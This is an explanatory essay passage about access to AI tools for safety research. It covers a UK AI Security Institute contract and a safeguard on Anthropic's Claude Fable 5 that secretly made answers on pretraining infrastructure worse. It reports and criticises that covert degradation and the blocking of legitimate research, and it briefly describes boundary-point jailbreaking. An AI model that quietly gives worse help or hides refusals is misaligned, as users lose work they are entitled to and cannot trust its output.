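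The institute buys research as well as producing it. DSIT's official notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract awarded to Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025. The work is research and evaluation, and nothing in the notice suggests it includes pretraining. Eighteen organisations bid, and quality counted for 70 per cent of the decision, price for 20 and social value for 10. The initial estimate was £2.5 million, and the notice gives no reason for the doubling.

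The contract's stated purpose is to support "key decision-makers" on security risks and how to reduce them. The award notice shows how the department scored the bids, but it contains no terms on who owns the results or whether the contractor may publish them, including findings the department dislikes. This is weak evidence of secrecy, since an award notice is a summary and such terms would normally be in the contract itself.

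The arrangements that involve pretraining have the same gap. The AI Security Institute has given Geodesic cash, and computing time worth several times as much. No published terms show whether the institute reviews Geodesic's papers, or what happens to an allocation if the two disagree. The institute may impose no conditions at all. If so, publishing the agreement would be an easy way to show it and would protect the institute's reputation as much as Geodesic's.

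Governments may also want some results kept secret. If a study with a government partner tested a filter for real weapons knowledge instead of a proxy, officials might not allow anyone to release the resulting models and data. That could be the right decision for public safety, but it would leave outsiders in the same position as with a company's internal study.

### When the research assistant belongs to a company

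Owning a cluster no longer guarantees a group control over its own work. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, nearly everyone in technical AI safety relies heavily on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. The strongest agents use company-owned models, and a company can change what its model will help with at any time.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the system card described a new safeguard against work on frontier language models, meaning the most advanced ones. Its targets included building pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure, the software that lets many processors train one model. A safety group needs both to train a model from scratch. Fable would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would make the answer worse by changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal signals or adding a small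 set of trained weights. Anthropic would not tell the user it had done this.

Anthropic said it was worried that Fable could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who have weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already ban using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that an automatic safeguard would also stop people who ignore the terms. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Groups that pretrain models would be affected more than these averages suggest, because the flagged requests would be concentrated among them.

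The secrecy was worse for research than the restriction, because a scientist who gets a refusal can use another tool, while one who gets subtly worse code may run a five-day training job with it and blame the result on the hypothesis. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also points out that users can't report a mistaken flag they never see, so Anthropic would have had trouble making the safeguard more accurate. The essay suggests that the secrecy may have been meant to hinder automated attacks such as boundary-point jailbreaking, which improve by checking whether each attempt triggers a warning.

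Critics quickly protested, including open-model researchers, former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually side with the company, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Jeremy Howard, who runs the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. This is a real conflict of interest. The safeguard might slow dangerous competitors, but it would also slow those that pose no danger, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight Anthropic gave each aim.

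Anthropic kept the restriction, but within about a day it apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Fable now sends flagged requests to an older Opus model, as it does with cybersecurity and biology requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

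Anthropic says in the revised system card that the classifiers are narrow and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. O'Brien highlights one task they flag for his team, the analysis of GPU profiling traces, which are detailed records of how processors spend their time during a job. Fable still helps the team launch and monitor training runs without trouble, and he says only that this is the first case where such a safeguard "might materially affect" his research.

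So far, one researcher has reported a possible slowdown. By a rough calculation, if profiling let a team train 20 per cent faster, each of EleutherAI's full runs would have taken about 2,600 fewer GPU-hours, worth $5,200 at the assumed rent. A team that fails to find such a gain pays for the extra hours on every run. An experienced engineer could find it without Fable, and Opus might be nearly as good at helping, so the actual loss could be much smaller. One reader of the essay reported that Fable had switched to Opus because of the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and said the work was so good that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

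Anthropic itself has advertised how useful this kind of work can be. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, describes how Mythos 5.1 made seven open biology models run up to 2.5 times faster by writing custom GPU code, and says such optimisation is often too expensive for academic labs. That project sped up finished models, whereas O'Brien wants to speed up training, but both depend on finding where a GPU wastes time.

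One way to exempt safety researchers would be to verify them. Lambert argues in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academic and nonprofit researchers access without these safeguards. Lambert led post-training for Ai2's Olmo models, so he has an interest, but the proposal is practical because Anthropic already runs or plans such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The September announcement mentions no equivalent for AI research, and doesn't say whether the safeguard on frontier model development has changed.

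The classifier can't distinguish a safety group from a competitor, because both have the same profiling traces. A programme of this kind would help by checking who is asking, but it would also let Anthropic decide which groups count as genuine safety researchers. A group that had just published an embarrassing result about Claude might worry that its access wouldn't be renewed. An outside body could do the vetting, though the obvious candidate in Britain, the AI Security Institute, has ties to both sides.

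The terms of service also leave independent developers unsure what they may do. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the consumer version, which bans using Claude for competing products, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this might bar a nonprofit from using Claude to help pretrain an open model that competes with Anthropic's. There is no sign that Anthropic has enforced the rule this way, and organisations with business accounts may have different terms.

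A group could avoid all this by using an open-weight model as its assistant, since nobody else can change a model that runs on the group's own machines. O'Brien says his team hasn't tried it. Claude works well for them, they have built a lot of their own software around it, and for such a small team, switching would be more trouble than putting up with the safeguards.
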